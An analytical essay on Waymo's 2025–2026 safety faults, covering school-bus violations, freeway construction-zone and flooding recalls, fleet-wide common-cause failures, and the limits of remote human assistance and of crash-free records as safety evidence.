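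Another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, Talk1370 reported. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)).

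The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because Waymo's fleet was growing and the later period may have been longer. To measure the fix's effect, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars had encountered a stopped school bus. The agency asked for that information in December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Knowing how often Waymo's cars meet stopped school buses would help to test the company's claim that they now do better than human drivers around them. Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations in a school year, most of them by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Suppose there were 5,000 violations, 25 of them by Waymo's cars. Waymo would be better than average only if its cars made up more than 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped buses.

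### Why the fix may not have held

The fix may have worked, but on only one of several faults that cause the cars to pass stopped school buses. Education Week (2026) counted nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, which suggests that some happened before the August release that Waymo blamed. In a January case in Austin, described below, the car stopped and drove on only after a remote helper gave it a wrong answer. If so, an engineer who fixes one fault will still see violations from the others.

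Another possibility is that the cars had not properly learned what to look for. School buses and the other parts of the scene are common, but the right response depends on how they combine. A car may pass a parked bus with its arm folded, but must wait if the arm is out. The red lights flash, so a single camera image may show them dark. On an undivided street, oncoming traffic has to stop too. A network can learn light patterns from buses in a parking lot, but probably not much about how a bus stop looks in traffic with children around.

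Retraining is also an indirect way to change one behaviour. A network has no written rule for engineers to edit, so they add examples of stopped buses and train it again to reduce its error across all the examples. The network may then stop for the buses in the new examples without having learned to stop for others.

Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes this problem worse but calls the idea speculation. Waymo's recall report offers little support for it. It says that a change to one part of the system upset the balance between two aims, and that the remedy was to stop the car from putting the wrong one first. That sounds more like a conventional software conflict. But the report doesn't explain how Waymo made the change, so it doesn't rule out Koopman's explanation for the later violations.

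Other people in the industry expect newer AI to help. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that collecting edge cases one by one fails because new ones keep appearing. Olson thinks a system that can reason about how people behave would need much less data, as a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons does. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, sees end-to-end models as a step towards such a system.

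Koopman and Carlson could both be right, because an end-to-end network might handle more new situations correctly and still be harder to fix when it gets one wrong. In Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, it would start with fewer faults, but each would cause more failures before engineers removed it.

### Freeway closures and floods

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. The following spring its cars drove into closed construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a freeway ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added precautions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and in June recalled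 the software in 3,871 cars.

Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update was meant to improve on both points and make a car slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The fix did not reliably keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It issued a second recall for closed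 lanes, and a separate one because its cars did not always stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal fault when it filed that recall, but was still working on the closed-lane fault.

A flooded road led to another recall in 2026. An empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

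The mileage figures below are estimates from Waymo's published totals and its weekly pace.

| Fault | How it came to light | Driverless miles by then |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, September 2025 | A media report, Waymo's monitoring and cameras on buses | 120 million |
| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | Waymo's review of 13 incidents | 225 to 250 million |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | One car's encounter with the water | 230 million |
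| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Eleven more incidents | 320 to 345 million |

These totals overstate Waymo's experience with freeways, which was only a few months old when the first cars entered the Phoenix construction zones.

School buses and roadworks were known hazards. McKnight and Adams had listed construction in 1970, and Waymo had designed its cars to deal with school buses. The company seems to have been surprised by how two sensible aims interacted. Keeping out of a school bus's way is usually good, but it can conflict with staying stopped for the bus. Avoiding hazards on a freeway is also usually good, but the easiest way to do it can lead between two construction cones. A car could pass a separate test of each aim and still fail when they conflict. Twenty such aims make 190 pairs, and an update that changes how strongly the car weighs one aim can upset its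 balance with any of the other 19.

### Failures shared by the whole fleet

The 13 construction-zone incidents happened on three days. If they had been independent and equally likely to fall on any of the 38 days from the first to the last, the chance of seven or more on a given day would have been less than one in ten million. They came in clusters because many cars with the same software met the same closures.

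A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 stalled hundreds of Waymo cars and snarled traffic across the city, according to Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. Koopman told Yoshida that human drivers each react a little differently to a dead traffic light, while computer drivers all react the same way. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure.

An average rate can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and in a power cut each has a 2% chance of getting stuck.

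- If the failures are independent, about 20 cars get stuck in each power cut, and more than 40 almost never do.
- If all the cars react identically, none gets stuck in 49 power cuts out of 50, and all 1,000 get stuck in the other one.

Both cases average 20 stuck cars per power cut, so the failure rate per mile is the same. But drivers can get around 20 stuck cars far more easily than 1,000, and 1,000 could block fire engines and ambulances just when people need them.

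Shared failures also weaken the evidence from test miles. The 3 / r rule treats each mile as a separate trial, but for this failure each power cut the fleet goes through is one trial. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one power cut in 20 would stall the fleet, Waymo would need about 60 power cuts without a stall, however many miles its cars drove in between.

Koopman has proposed a full rehearsal in San Francisco before the next big earthquake, similar to the emergency exercises that American airports must hold every three years. People would find out which assumptions were wrong without waiting for a disaster. A rehearsal would provide far fewer than 60 trials, but it could expose a fault that affects every car, because one trial is enough to reveal such a fault.

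### Asking a person for help

When a robotaxi's software has low confidence in what to do, it can request help from a remote assistant, who sees the car's surroundings on a screen and answers a question or suggests an action. The industry currently relies on these assistants for problems nobody anticipated, because a person can apply common sense to them.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a failure in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus on the other side of the street, then sent a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and on that advice the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one after it, and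 nobody crashed.

Koopman lists four requirements. The car must detect when it needs help, and the helper must have an adequate view of the situation. The helper also needs enough time and authority to deal with it. The company must keep helpers' mistakes rare, because a car that needs help telling whether a light is red has no good way to detect a wrong answer.

Knowing when to ask for help is probably the hardest part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses. In 900 cases the car recognises the bus and waits. In 95 it asks for help, and 2% of the answers are wrong. In the other five it is confident but wrong, and drives on without asking. That makes about seven violations, and perfect answers would prevent only about two of them. The cars that drove past the ramp closures in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, so the signs did not prompt a request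 for help. Machine learning systems tend to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations, so many of the problems nobody anticipated are likely to be among the confident errors.

Helpers also need time to understand a complicated scene. Koopman thinks this may take tens of seconds or longer, partly because the important clue, such as a "road closed" sign, may be a quarter of a mile behind the car. At 65 mph, a car travels more than a third of a mile in 20 seconds. Cruise's staff connected to the car in San Francisco within about five seconds, but that was already too late. The June update to Waymo's software may help, since a car that slows down when it suspects a construction zone gives the helper longer to respond.

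A helper who understands the situation may still lack the authority to act, for example if company policy forbids moving a car remotely. Waymo's June remedy included giving remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a freeway construction zone.

A failure shared by many cars can also overwhelm the remote helpers. If 400 cars ask for help at once and 40 people each need 30 seconds per car, the last car gets its answer after five minutes. If each request takes five minutes, the last car waits 50 minutes. Companies save money by having few helpers per car, but this works only while cars need help at different times. Remote assistance can therefore reduce the failure rate on an ordinary day but still fail in an earthquake, when many cars may need help at once.

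### How much the lack of injuries proves

Waymo's defenders can reply that these faults hurt nobody, that the company found and fixed them, and that its cars crashed far less often than human drivers during the same period. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January 2026 that none of the school-bus incidents involved a collision (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents of October and November.

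Waymo updated every car eight weeks after the first school-bus case it knew of, which is faster than any government can correct a habit in all human drivers. Its cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus, so they may have been less dangerous than a human driver who passes one without noticing it.

But the lack of collisions is weak evidence that the violations posed little danger. By late January 2026, Austin and Atlanta had counted about 33 violations between them. By the 3 / r rule, 33 violations without a collision support an upper limit of about 9% on the chance that a violation ends with the car hitting someone, a risk few parents would accept.

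Even that worst case would hardly have changed Waymo's overall record. A 9% chance of a collision in each of the 33 violations would mean about three collisions. If all three had caused serious injuries, Waymo would have had six serious crashes by June 2026 instead of three, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. The low crash rate is therefore real, but it is very weak evidence about the risk to a child getting off a bus.

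A Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, though not because of the school-bus fault. The Santa Monica Daily Press reported that a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, and that the student reported minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough so close to a school.

Waymo has only partly succeeded in finding and repairing its faults. Its monitoring caught one school-bus case, but Austin's school district learned how often its buses were being passed from cameras on the buses. Most dangerous moments happen with no such camera nearby. Violations continued after the school-bus update, and cars entered closed lanes again after the construction-zone update.

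The more dependable remedy has been to stop driving where the fault occurs. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone. But a company can restrict its cars only after someone has identified the danger, and only if it is willing to give up the service. Waymo gave up freeway trips, but to avoid school buses it would have had to take its cars off Austin's streets for eight hours of every school day, as the district had asked.
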